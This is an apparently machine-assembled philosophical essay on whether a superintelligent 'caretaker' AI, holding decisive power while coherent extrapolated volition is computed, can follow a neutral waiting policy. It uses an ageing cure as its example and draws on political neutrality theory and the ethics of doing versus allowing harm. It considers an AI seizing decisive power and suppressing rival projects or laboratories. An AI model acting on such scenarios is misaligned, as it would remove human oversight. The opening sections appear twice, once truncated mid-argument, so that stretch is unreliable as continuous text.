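# Can a superintelligent caretaker's holding policy be neutral?

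## The caretaker, the extrapolation procedure and the waiting period

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that thinks far better than people do about nearly everything. Much of the debate about such a machine concerns what goals it should have. Some proposals defer that question by saying the machine should first work out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, and only then reshape the world to match.

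Suppose a machine like that gains decisive power, so that no government or rival system could stop it. It is a *caretaker* if it holds that power in trust until it has its final goals. It works out those goals through an *extrapolation procedure*, and the result is the *verdict*. The *waiting period* runs from the day it gains power to the day of the verdict. The caretaker needs a rule for how to act during this period, even if the rule is to do nothing, and that rule is its *holding policy*.

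The cautious rule is to keep things as they are. Suppose the caretaker knows of a safe cure for ageing on its first day and expects the extrapolation procedure to take ten years. If it follows the cautious rule, everyone who dies of old age in those ten years dies of something it could have prevented. The cure matters a great deal because, as Nick Bostrom stresses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, everyone now alive is on course to die within a few decades. Critics of the cautious rule call it a substantive choice about who lives, made before the procedure has produced a result. Its defenders can reply that handing out the cure is the substantive choice. Whether either policy could count as neutral depends partly on which sense of "neutral" is meant.

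### Why extrapolate at all

The best-known extrapolation procedure is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He guesses that the diamond is in box A, but it is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his volition is box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was. CEV extends this idea to all living people and to much harder kinds of ignorance. The AI models what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer, and it acts only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement is weighted, so a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused wish of 60%.

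Yudkowsky prefers this procedure to writing down a list of good values because he thinks any list would leave things out. What people care about can be represented as a sum of components, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x), where the 245 is only for illustration. A programmer who gives the machine ten moral principles captures at most ten of these terms, and captures them imprecisely, because humans interpret a phrase like "do no harm" using a shared emotional background that the machine lacks. The machine then pursues its ten terms and disregards the other 235, which could produce a world where people are safe from harm but have no freedom.

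Lists of values also become outdated. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on a website about AI alignment, uses the ancient Greeks as an example. If they had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and their descendants would have had no way to undo the request. They needed to give the machine a question it could answer on their behalf, with an answer that could improve on their opinions.

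Yudkowsky did not claim that this removes the programmers' influence. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he wrote, and he thought different workable starting points might lead to different futures. He did not devote a section to the period before the verdict, but several of his provisions are relevant to it, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

### Provisions for an unfinished answer

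Yudkowsky named three ways an extrapolation can fail to give a clean result. Spread is unpredictability, as when the model cannot predict whether someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would refuse the banana if offered it and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person whose wish it supposedly is. It ranges from wishes the person would agree with as soon as someone explained them to wishes they would find incomprehensible.

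Where humanity's course shows a lot of spread, the AI should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". This is the closest the essay comes to a holding policy, and it requires more than inactivity, because some options disappear if the AI does nothing. For example, someone who dies in year two of a ten-year wait can't make a decision in year ten.

The procedure ought to be conservative about "yes" and sensitive to "no", because spread, muddle and distance should weaken the case for making a specific thing happen much faster than the case for preventing one. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that humanity's very distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. That may be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

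It is easy to read this as advice to leave the world alone, and I think that reading is wrong on the text.

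## The caretaker, the extrapolation procedure and the waiting period

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that thinks far better than people do about nearly everything, including science, engineering and strategy. Much of the debate about such a machine concerns what goals it should have. Under one family of proposals, the machine should first work out what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected longer, and only then reshape the world to match.

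Suppose a superintelligent machine gains decisive power, so that no government or rival system could stop it. It is a *caretaker* if it holds that power in trust until it has its final goals. It works out those goals through an *extrapolation procedure*, and the result is the *verdict*. The *waiting period* runs from the day it gains power to the day of the verdict. The caretaker needs some rule for this period, even if the rule is to do nothing, and that rule is its *holding policy*.

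The cautious rule is to keep things as they are. Suppose a caretaker knows a safe cure for ageing on its first day and expects the extrapolation procedure to take ten years. If it follows the rule, everyone who dies of old age in those ten years dies of something it could have prevented. The cure matters a great deal because everyone now alive is on course to die within a few decades, as Nick Bostrom stresses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Critics of the cautious rule call it a substantive choice about who lives, made before the procedure has produced a result. Its defenders can reply that handing out the cure is the substantive choice. Whether either policy could count as neutral depends partly on which of several senses of the word is meant.

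### Why extrapolate at all

The best-known extrapolation procedure is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A, but it is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was. CEV extends this idea to all living people and to much harder kinds of ignorance. The AI models what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer, and it acts only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement is weighted, so a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused wish of 60%.

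Yudkowsky argues that this procedure is worth the trouble because any list of good values would leave things out. If what people care about is a sum of components, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x), where the 245 is only for illustration, a programmer who gives the machine ten moral principles captures at most ten of them. Even those are captured imprecisely, because a human who hears "do no harm" fills in the meaning from a shared emotional background that the machine lacks. The machine then pursues its ten terms and disregards the other 235, which could produce a world where people are safe from harm but have no freedom.

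Lists of values also become outdated. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on a website about AI alignment, uses the ancient Greeks as an example. If they had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and their descendants could not have reversed the choice. The Greeks needed to give the machine a question that it could answer on their behalf, and whose answer could improve on their opinions.

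Yudkowsky did not claim that this removes the programmers' influence. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he wrote, and he acknowledged that different workable starting points might lead to different futures. He did not devote a section to the time before the verdict, but several of his provisions affect it, and they have different implications for what should happen then.

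### Provisions for an unfinished answer

Yudkowsky had three terms for ways an extrapolation can fail to give a clean result: spread, muddle and distance. Spread is unpredictability, as when the model cannot predict whether someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as with a person who would not want the banana if he got it and would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person who supposedly holds it. The distance is short if the person would agree as soon as someone explained the wish, and long if they would find it incomprehensible.

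Where humanity's course shows a lot of spread, the AI should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". This is the closest the essay comes to a holding policy. Leaving options open requires more than inactivity, because some options disappear if the AI does nothing. For example, someone who dies in year two of a ten-year wait can't make any decision in year ten.

The procedure should also be conservative about "yes" and sensitive to "no", because spread, muddle and distance should weaken the case for making a specific thing happen much more than the case for preventing one. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. That may be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

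The "no" applies to outcomes, whoever brings them about, so an AI that detects a strong enough "no" has to intervene. In the cheesecake example, this means stopping people from destroying things, so the asymmetry isn't advice to leave the world alone. Whether it favours withholding the cure depends on how the choice is described, and Yudkowsky supplied no rule for picking the description. It favours delay if the cure is described as a new way of life that the caretaker would be steering people into, but haste if deaths from ageing are described as losses that wiser selves would be desperate to prevent.

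A different provision covers an AI that cannot make sense of what it finds. Instead of guessing, a young AI facing too much chaos leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or goes through a controlled shutdown. This is sensible for a system with programmers standing by and little power over anything, but it suits a caretaker badly, because a caretaker that switches itself off may be the only thing keeping some other danger in check.

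The programmers have an off switch too. Yudkowsky wrote that until they set the AI irrevocably in motion, they can always say "No", and humanity will be "no worse off than before". "Before" here means the world without the AI. A man who dies of old age the week after the programmers say "No" is no worse off than he was in that world, but he has lost his life compared with a world in which the AI gives him the cure. Yudkowsky also considered the loss from not running the AI in the same discussion. He thought it might be better to keep trying variants of the procedure, despite accusations of rigging the result, than to give up and let humanity perish.

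Partway through the essay, he withdrew some of this caution because he had come to think that he was conflating two projects. One was an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure whose only purpose is to find out what humanity wants. The other was a Nice Place to Live, a world that people might be content to inhabit under CEV's management. The rules about coherence and influence, including the asymmetry between "yes" and "no", belonged to the second project. In the initial dynamic, they could make it too hard to gather enough agreement to move away from whatever the programmers first wrote. He would include them there only if they did not have that effect.

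A reader who cites CEV for the principle "when in doubt, change nothing" is therefore relying on rules that their inventor had already downgraded. He was worried about inertia in rewriting the procedure and wasn't discussing people who die in the meantime, so his worry was narrower than the one about the withheld cure. But in both cases the worry is that a rule of caution favours whatever situation existed when the rule took effect.

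In discussing the Nice Place to Live, Yudkowsky suggested that humanity's extrapolated volition should choose a small set of background rules for the world, more like laws of nature than legal regulations. His example of a rule already in force was that people age, weaken, slowly lose neurons and die, which he called the diametric opposite of what he would prefer. On this view, a caretaker that withholds the cure leaves in place a rule it could have suspended. However, Yudkowsky assigned the task of changing the rule to the extrapolated volition, so the passage does not justify a caretaker acting before the verdict.

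The same limit applies to "emergency first aid", the phrase in the essay that sounds most like permission to help. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to apply first aid to civilisation without doing humanity's work for it. The authority to give this aid comes from extrapolated wishes that already agree, at least roughly. He thought a crude model of those wishes might be enough, and that the more obvious the need, the more likely people's wishes were to converge on meeting it.

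If that last guess is right, the extrapolation might produce its verdict in parts. If nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes agree about ageing, a rough early extrapolation could show this within days, and the caretaker could release the cure without waiting for answers to harder questions. Withholding the cure remains a problem only if no trustworthy partial result comes early, or if the early result is that people's extrapolated wishes about ageing are divided.

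### Later versions, and longer waits

Arbital's later statement of CEV changes the schedule. It describes CEV as a poor target for anyone's first advanced AI because CEV is too complicated to get right on one attempt. If powerful general AI is twenty years away or less, Arbital recommends that a project start with a Task AGI, a system that carries out limited jobs, and use it for some relatively simple act that ends the immediate danger. Everybody could agree in advance to try CEV next. Much of the wait therefore comes before any extrapolation begins, while people hold the power. This doesn't help anyone who is dying, but it does change who is responsible for the delay.

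Arbital's proposal also tolerates more disagreement. The AI does not intervene where people's wishes fail to cohere, so it would keep people from being turned into paperclips but would not choose their pizza toppings. Imperfect coherence does not justify helping nobody, however, since the AI could at least give starving people pizza with a topping they currently like. The proposal also does not allow extrapolation by simply letting history run to see what people come to value, because in a thousand years everyone might have accidentally put themselves in a state of bliss while altering their own brains.

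An unnamed reader, commenting beneath Arbital's statement, imagined becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to behave decently. He could redistribute everything equally or do nothing, but people would justifiably object to both, and he saw no simple story about which is right. On this view, doing nothing is a proposal with its own winners and losers, and it needs as much justification as any other.

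*Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), contains the current short statement of CEV. Under it, the AI needs to solve only enough of life's problems that the result is unlikely to be catastrophically bad. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the whole topic as a distraction for now, because nobody can yet give an AI any precise goal and they think the urgent task is to stop people from building a superintelligence at all.

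There are good practical reasons to wait, whoever holds the power. Somebody has to learn how brains encode moral judgement and find the bugs that early versions of any system contain, and a botched extrapolation could lock in the wrong future permanently. Three extra years of checking may be a small loss by comparison. But beyond some point, waiting must lose more than it gains, even for someone who cares only about the far future, because stars burn their fuel and cosmic expansion carries galaxies out of reach in the meantime. Someone who also cares about the people alive today should expect that point to come sooner.

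Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a mildly superhuman AI with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, which would hold dangerous technology in check while people worked out what kind of superintelligence they wanted. It would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he admitted was arbitrary. Meanwhile it would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, so it would release a cure. It would also have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe one would require solving most of the problems it is meant to postpone.

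### Four holding policies

The possible rules for a waiting period shade into one another, but four are distinct enough to name.

- *Non-intervention*: the caretaker runs the extrapolation procedure and otherwise leaves the world alone.
- *Guarding*: it prevents catastrophes and irreversible changes, and nothing else.
- *Freezing*: it keeps the main features of the world as they were on the first day.
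- *First aid*: it guards, and it also relieves the harms that nearly everyone wants relieved.

The last holding policy, first aid, takes its name from Yudkowsky's phrase. Unlike his version, it begins on day one, before the extrapolation procedure has produced any results.

On an ordinary day the caretaker would act roughly as follows.

| Event | Non-intervention | Guarding | Freezing | First aid |
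|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory is about to release a virus that could end civilisation | Does nothing | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| A company is about to switch on a rival superintelligence | Does nothing | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| A child is starving in a war zone | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Feeds the child |
| Voters adopt a radically new constitution | Does nothing | Does nothing, if they can repeal it | May block it | Does nothing, if they can repeal it |
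| A woman of 84 is dying of old age | Does nothing | Does nothing | Depends on what it is freezing | Cures her, if ageing is on the list |

In the second row, strict non-intervention can defeat the purpose of waiting, because a caretaker that lets a rival launch may not survive to deliver a verdict. The smallest fix is to let the caretaker intervene only against rivals. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) lists twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, including something close to this, a "Gatekeeper" that interferes as little as necessary to prevent another superintelligence. Even this small exception has a lasting effect, since technological progress in that scenario is "forever stymied".

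What counts as guarding depends on the meaning of "irreversible". A death is as irreversible as any loss can be for the person who dies. Guarding is therefore separate from first aid only if "irreversible" is judged at the scale of civilisations, so that the loss of a species or a form of government counts and the loss of one old woman does not. That reading may be defensible, but it needs an argument about what matters, not just a definition of the word.

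Freezing the world "as it was" is similarly ambiguous. On the first day, about eight billion people are alive, and people are dying and being replaced at a certain rate. The caretaker could preserve that pattern and let the deaths continue, or it could keep those particular people alive, which would require handing out the cure at once.

To give first aid, a caretaker needs a list, before the verdict, of the harms that nearly everyone wants relieved. Hunger and untreated infection clearly belong on it. Ageing is a harder case. Most people who fall ill with the diseases of age want treatment, but some believe that a natural span is part of a good human life, and a cure would also let dictators rule for longer. A caretaker could offer the cure only to those who ask for it. That would respect the objectors' choices about their own lives, but they would still have to live in a society where their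 neighbours no longer grow old.

The policies differ more if human scientists discover the same cure in year three. Under non-intervention, the caretaker lets them sell it. Under first aid, with ageing on the list, people have had it since the first day. Under guarding, the caretaker has to decide whether an end to ageing would change civilisation irreversibly. If it decides that it would, it must suppress the drug, as it must under a freeze on the pattern. The caretaker is then withholding a working treatment from people who are dying without it, which is no longer "leaving things as they are".

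## What it would mean for a holding policy to be neutral

The argument that a holding policy cannot be neutral has four premises. Applied to a caretaker that withholds the cure for ageing, it runs like this:

1. The caretaker could have changed each of the outcomes in question, such as whether a particular woman of 84 dies, at little cost.
2. It knows this.
3. Knowingly settling on one feasible outcome over another is choosing between them.
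4. A choice of this kind needs a ranking of the outcomes.
5. So the holding policy contains a value judgement.

Premises 1 and 2 are true of the cure because the example stipulates them. In a real wait they would be true of fewer outcomes. Even a superintelligence might not foresee which couples will meet because it left the world alone, and it can't choose between outcomes that it can't tell apart. The reference to cost matters less than it seems to, because a caretaker that declined to save the woman would still be choosing even if it could save her only at enormous cost, though the cost affects whether the choice is bad.

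A defender might attack premise 3 by saying that the caretaker only follows a rule. If its designers built it to run the extrapolation procedure and never to think about medicine, it never compares a world with the cure to a world without it. But the designers could have made that comparison, so the choice was theirs. Yudkowsky's remark that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision" applies here too.

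Premise 4 is the weakest, because people often choose without ranking outcomes. A teacher with one spare concert ticket draws a name from a hat. A bank clerk who refuses to open the vault for a customer with a sad story is following a rule about her own conduct, and doesn't work out whether the money would do more good elsewhere. A caretaker could have a similar rule, such as making no large changes until the verdict authorises them. Somebody still needs a reason to install that rule, perhaps that an AI with unfinished goals is likely to make serious mistakes. That reason is a value judgement, either that avoiding those mistakes matters more than the lives lost or that nobody should weigh the two against each other. So a weaker conclusion still holds, that the policy depends on some judgement about what matters, but not necessarily on the judgement that the woman's death is acceptable, let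 alone that ageing is good.

### Chosen, not neutral, wrong

Whether waiting is chosen, whether it is neutral and whether it is wrong are separate questions. Premises 1 to 3 show that waiting is chosen, but not that it isn't neutral, because people can choose to be neutral, even for partisan reasons. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political theorist Alan Patten gives the example of the United States staying out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden, which has also stayed out. The American decision is deliberate and self-interested, but the United States is still neutral between Denmark and Norway. A policy can therefore rest on a value judgement and still be neutral between the parties it affects.

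A policy can lack neutrality without being wrong. Patten defends neutrality as a *pro tanto* requirement on governments, meaning that it always carries some weight but can be outweighed. Yudkowsky was relaxed about the programmers' influence on the future. He observed that a bird chirping outside their window might also have a huge impact, and thought the programmers' job was to avoid being jerks about their influence.

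A neutral policy can also be wrong. A caretaker that lets an asteroid destroy the Earth favours no religion, nation or age group over another.

Someone who thinks that withholding the cure is wrong therefore needs a further premise, for example that anyone who can save a life while sacrificing almost nothing ought to do so. With such a premise, the critic may not need to mention neutrality. Whether allowing a death is as bad as causing one is a separate dispute. The argument from neutrality removes an excuse, because if waiting is a choice based on a value judgement, the designers can't avoid defending it by saying that they took no position.

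### Aim, justification and effect

Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether a liberal state should be neutral between *conceptions of the good*, people's views about what makes a life worth living. Richard Arneson, a critic of neutrality, writes in *Liberal neutrality on the good: An autopsy* (2003) that its supporters see it as religious tolerance extended to every controversy about how to live.

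Patten distinguishes several meanings of neutrality. A state violates neutrality of aim if it adopts a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful. It violates neutrality of justification if its fundamental reason for the policy involves a judgement about the value of a particular conception. It violates neutrality of effect if the policy makes one conception more or less successful than it would be under some baseline, and the state does nothing to offset this for rival conceptions. "Successful" can mean having more followers or being easier to live by, a distinction Patten adapts from the philosopher Joseph Raz, another critic of neutrality.

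These definitions are about ways of life, whereas withholding the cure mainly divides people by whether they will live until the verdict. The definitions still apply fairly easily, because a dead person can't live by any conception of the good.

A caretaker could withhold the cure only to avoid mistakes, or release it only to keep people alive to pursue whatever they care about. Both aims are neutral. Withholding the cure so that more people would come to accept mortality would violate neutrality of aim. Patten thinks tests based on intentions are too easy to pass. Suppose legislators establish the majority's church because they expect this to make citizens respect the state, and they have no opinion on whether the religion is true. Their aim and justification are both neutral, but an established church is one of the clearest examples of a non-neutral policy. A caretaker that kept every current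 ruler in office for the sake of public order would also pass these tests.

Neutrality of justification depends on why the caretaker withholds the cure. The policy is not neutral in this sense if the caretaker's reason is that a natural lifespan is part of a good life. It seems neutral if the reason is that the caretaker might be wrong about how the cure would affect society, because that reason ranks no way of life above another. But the cure is assumed to be medically safe, so the remaining danger is unwelcome social change, and the caretaker has to judge that danger worse than a large number of certain deaths. It is hard to see how the caretaker could do this without some view of how much extra life is worth. The caretaker might instead argue that doing harm is worse than allowing it. This is a view about right conduct rather than the good life, so the policy would be neutral on Patten's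 definition, though people who reject the view may feel just as imposed upon.

*State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* discusses a similar complaint by Charles Larmore about John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty. On Larmore's reading, Mill's principles are neutral between ways of life but their justification is not, because it appeals to the value of individuality, which many people dispute. A holding policy could likewise have even-handed rules but a contested reason for adopting them.

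Patten accepts this structure. He grounds neutrality in self-determination, by which he means a fair opportunity for people to pursue the conception of the good that they actually hold, and he doesn't claim that this value is itself neutral. If self-determination is also the reason for waiting until humanity's wishes are known, then it counts against withholding the cure, because the people who die lose the opportunity that the wait was supposed to protect. It also limits what objectors to the cure can demand. On Patten's account, the state owes no neutrality to a conception of the good that is hostile to other people's self-determination. A man has the right to refuse the cure for himself, but if he insists that his neighbours go without it too, he is asking the caretaker to override their choices in order to respect his own.

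Withholding the cure is not neutral in effect, because a student of 20 will probably survive a ten-year wait and the woman of 84 probably won't. But releasing it isn't neutral in effect either. It is bad for people waiting for an inheritance or a promotion, and it makes life harder for communities organised around one generation giving way to the next. Patten, following Arneson and a 1989 article by Will Kymlicka, thinks that virtually no policy is neutral in effect. Boring and unpopular ways of life survive less easily under basic liberties than in a society that locks people into them, and a fair distribution of wealth makes things harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals don't think they owe anyone compensation for this. A critic who shows only that a holding policy has uneven effects has shown something that is true of every alternative. It is more useful to compare the size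 of the losses, and losing decades of life is much worse than waiting longer for a promotion.

Patten's own proposal is neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to help or hinder rival conceptions of the good equally, whatever the results. For example, a town might open a public field to any team sport when it has plenty of softball players but too few cricketers for a game. The town has treated the two groups equally, even though only the softball players benefit much.

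Non-intervention does well by this standard because it withholds the cure from everyone equally. Offering the cure to anyone who asks does about as well. A fire brigade that protects a synagogue isn't favouring Judaism if it protects everyone else's buildings too. So equal treatment gives no reason to prefer withholding the cure to releasing it.

### What counts as the starting point

Any claim about effects needs a baseline. Non-intervention looks neutral in effect only if the right baseline is a world without the caretaker. American lawyers have argued about a similar assumption for a century.

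In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), Robert Hale attacked the idea that a government leaves people alone if it merely protects property and keeps the peace. His example is a man with no property who refuses to work for any employer. No law forbids eating, but property law forbids him to eat any existing food, because all of it belongs to somebody, and it keeps him off any land where he might grow his own. To make goods to sell, he would need machinery, which somebody also owns. The law therefore pushes him into working for an owner, and his wages depend partly on rules that the state enforces. Hale concludes that statesmen "cannot avoid interfering" with economic matters.

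Hale did not think that this made property wrong. He wrote that calling an act coercive does not condemn it, and he suspected that people deny the coercion in many innocent acts because the word sounds like an accusation. The designers of a caretaker are likely to hear a similar accusation when someone tells them that waiting is a choice.

Hale's argument applies to some holding policies better than others. The state in his example uses force to keep the hungry man away from the food. A caretaker does something similar if human scientists discover the cure and it suppresses their drug, as it might under guarding or freezing, or if it keeps its own formula secret and stops people from copying it. But under pure non-intervention, nobody is enforcing the woman's ageing. Hale distinguished between pressure from another person's will and pressure from the facts of nature. An employer who raises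 wages because his workers might quit is responding to their will, while a slave owner who feeds his slaves because hungry people work badly is responding to the facts of nature.

A defender of non-intervention can say that ageing is a fact of nature. The critic will reply that it stops being only a fact of nature once someone can end it at will. That reply brings back the question of whether allowing harm is like doing it, which Hale's point about property doesn't settle.

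Cass Sunstein made a related argument about baselines in "Lochner's Legacy", a 1987 law review article about *Lochner v. New York*. In that 1905 case, the Supreme Court struck down a law limiting bakery workers to 10 hours a day and 60 hours a week, holding by five votes to four that it violated liberty of contract (Reason, *Lochner and Liberty*). According to David Bernstein's summary in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), Sunstein thought the judges' main error was their choice of baseline, rather than exceeding their role, which is what many people remember the case for. The judges treated the market as part of nature, when it depended on the common law, a body of legal rules. They then judged legislation against that baseline, so redistributive laws looked unconstitutional.

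Bernstein argues that the history is wrong. He denies that the judges saw the common law as part of nature or tried to preserve a "natural" distribution of wealth. He also denies that the Court later abandoned *Lochner* because it realised government inaction was a mistaken baseline. Sunstein's *Reply* (2003) conceded that "Lochner's Legacy" was not a work of legal history and called Bernstein's article extremely valuable. But he thought Bernstein had not adequately explained how the Court understood the state's power to regulate. The Court believed this power did not extend to minimum wages or maximum hours, and Sunstein saw that belief as closely connected to the Court's use of common-law baselines.

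What the judges believed in 1905 doesn't matter much for a caretaker. Bernstein's three objections are historical and don't refute the conceptual point that a distribution produced partly by legal rules isn't neutral just because it came first. But that doesn't make changing the distribution neutral. The bakers' law, for example, came out of a contest between interest groups, which *Lochner v. New York: A Centennial Retrospective* examines.

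### Neutrality toward the verdict

Unlike a liberal state, a caretaker is waiting for an answer, so it can be neutral in another way. A holding policy is neutral toward the extrapolation procedure's verdict if it doesn't bias that verdict or reduce what anyone can do about it. This is difficult because the verdict comes from studying people, and the holding policy affects who those people are and what they are like.

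Yudkowsky would base the procedure on humanity's billions "as they exist today", and Arbital would base it on the people who are still alive. Arbital's reasons for leaving out the dead are that the living are a simple group for everyone to agree on and that the dead won't complain. But some people will die during the wait. If the procedure uses the population at the end of the wait, a caretaker that withholds the cure removes old people from the group whose wishes count.

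Suppose, for example, that 200 of every 1,000 people are old, and that on reflection 70% of the old and 46% of everyone else would want to preserve some tradition. That is 140 + 368 = 508 people in favour, a slim majority. During the wait, 100 of the old people die and 100 children are born, whose reflective wishes resemble those of the younger group. The number in favour falls to 508 − 70 + 46 = 484, so the majority disappears although nobody has changed their mind. CEV isn't a simple vote, and it would probably take no action on such an evenly divided question, but it does measure the strength of agreement, which the change in population would also affect.

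This effect vanishes if extrapolation removes the differences between generations. If old and young would want the same things after enough learning and reflection, the verdict doesn't depend on which of them survive. Yudkowsky expected extra knowledge and faster thinking to resolve disagreements that come from factual mistakes or poor reasoning, but he did not promise that they would resolve all disagreements.

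The wait can also change the survivors. Yudkowsky acknowledged that humanity's extrapolated volition may change as people make more decisions. People who spend ten years watching a machine let their parents die might come to hate it, or might persuade themselves that death at 84 is right. If the machine cures their parents, they might get used to being looked after and want more of it. The caretaker can't avoid this problem by predicting what people would eventually think and adopting those views. Arbital rejects this shortcut partly because the AI affects what people come to think.

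Yudkowsky noticed a related feedback problem in 2004. CEV checks whether present actions threaten things that people will later value, but its own output is one of the main forces shaping that future. He was still working out an order of evaluation that would avoid infinite recursion. A waiting period adds feedback earlier, because even before the procedure has produced any output, the holding policy shapes the people it will consult.

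### Fixing the population on day one

The obvious reply is to fix the population at the start. On its first day, the caretaker records who is alive and what their minds are like, and the procedure works only from that record. This fits Yudkowsky's proposal, which imagines the AI working from a complete readout of a person's brain or an approximate model of their mind. The 84-year-old woman then counts whether or not she survives, and the number of people in favour of the tradition stays at 508.

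Arbital uses a comparable trick in one version of its proposal, where the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors can veto the result for humanity as a whole. The modelled people might adjust their wishes to get past the veto, so the procedure deletes any concern about the veto from their minds before extrapolating their wishes.

If the records are good enough, fixing the population prevents the wait from changing what the procedure concludes, but it doesn't explain why day one is the right day to fix it. Arbital includes young children partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes. That reason applies equally to a child born in year three of the wait, and it doesn't apply to someone who will be dead by year ten. But Arbital also calls for a simple boundary around everyone in the current political process, which would include the dying woman and exclude the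 unborn child. The two reasons would pick out almost the same people if the procedure took an afternoon, but after ten years they pick out noticeably different groups, so someone has to decide between them. The commenter who imagined becoming dictator of the world listed other possible groups, including everyone who has ever lived and the people who would have existed in future generations. He doubted that any of them was an obvious point of agreement.

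The record also goes out of date. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity had yet to decide, and he expected people eventually to take over by voting directly. A verdict based on a ten-year-old record would not reflect anything people had decided since. If the wait lasted the 200 years Goertzel allowed his AI Nanny, and nobody received the cure, everyone in the record would be dead.

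Yudkowsky considered adding a final check, a Last Judge who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before the AI went ahead. If the judge looks at the end of the wait, he will have lived under the holding policy, so it could influence his answer even if it didn't influence the record.

A more serious problem is that counting someone's wishes doesn't keep her alive. Suppose the woman of 84 dies in year two, and applying the procedure to the record later shows that she should have had the cure. The policy was neutral about what the procedure would show, but it made it impossible for anyone to act on the result for her.

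Releasing the cure has risks of the same kind. A dictator who would have died in year four might use six more years in power to destroy institutions that the verdict would have protected. But this risk depends on politics, and a caretaker with decisive power could probably do something about it. If people can stop taking the cure, anyone who later agrees with the defenders of a natural span can do so.

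## Doing and allowing harm when the agent could prevent almost anything

A defender of non-intervention can admit that waiting is a choice and that people die because of it, but insist that the caretaker doesn't kill them: the woman of 84 dies of old age. This defence relies on the *doctrine of doing and allowing*, the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm. Most people accept some version of it. In an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver can reach five people before the tide drowns them only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think she must stop, even though the five will die.

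Critics reply that the distinction between doing and allowing harm collapses for an agent that could prevent almost anything. They might mean that nobody can separate what such an agent does from what it allows, since everything that happens is up to it, or that the distinction still exists but no longer matters. Either claim could be true of some uses of the cure and false of others, so the example needs three versions.

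- *Withholding*: the caretaker knows the cure and keeps it to itself.
- *Blocking*: a human laboratory finds its own cure, and the caretaker stops the laboratory from releasing it.
- *Withdrawing*: the caretaker supplies a treatment for ageing, then changes its holding policy and takes the treatment away.

### Drawing the line

On one simple test, an agent allows a harm if it would have happened had the agent never existed, and does the harm otherwise. The woman would have died anyway, so the caretaker merely allows her death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* collects counterexamples to this test. In one, from Shelly Kagan, a prince squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The king refuses and the prince starves. Without the elder brother, the prince would have inherited the throne and lived, yet the king has only let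 him die. A caretaker could easily be in the king's position. Without the caretaker, a rival project might have built an AI that released the cure, but it doesn't follow that the caretaker kills everyone who dies of old age.

The test also fails in the other direction. In Frances Howard-Snyder's example, an SS officer, Franz, tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the victim. The fact that a victim would have died anyway is therefore weak evidence about what an agent has done.

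Critics of the caretaker tend to use a different test, under which an agent does a harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent behaved differently. By that standard, the caretaker does every harm it could have prevented. But Kagan points out that this test abolishes the distinction between doing and allowing for everybody, regardless of their power. A man who watches Maude drown could have pulled her out, so on this test he drowned her.

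On Foot's own account, an agent does harm if it starts the sequence of events that leads to the harm, or keeps that sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped. An agent allows harm if it fails to stop the sequence, or enables it by removing a barrier that would have stopped it. The woman was ageing long before the caretaker existed, so a caretaker that withholds the cure allows the harm, however easily it could prevent it. Blocking and withdrawing look more like enabling, so a strict reader of Foot would have to call them allowing too.

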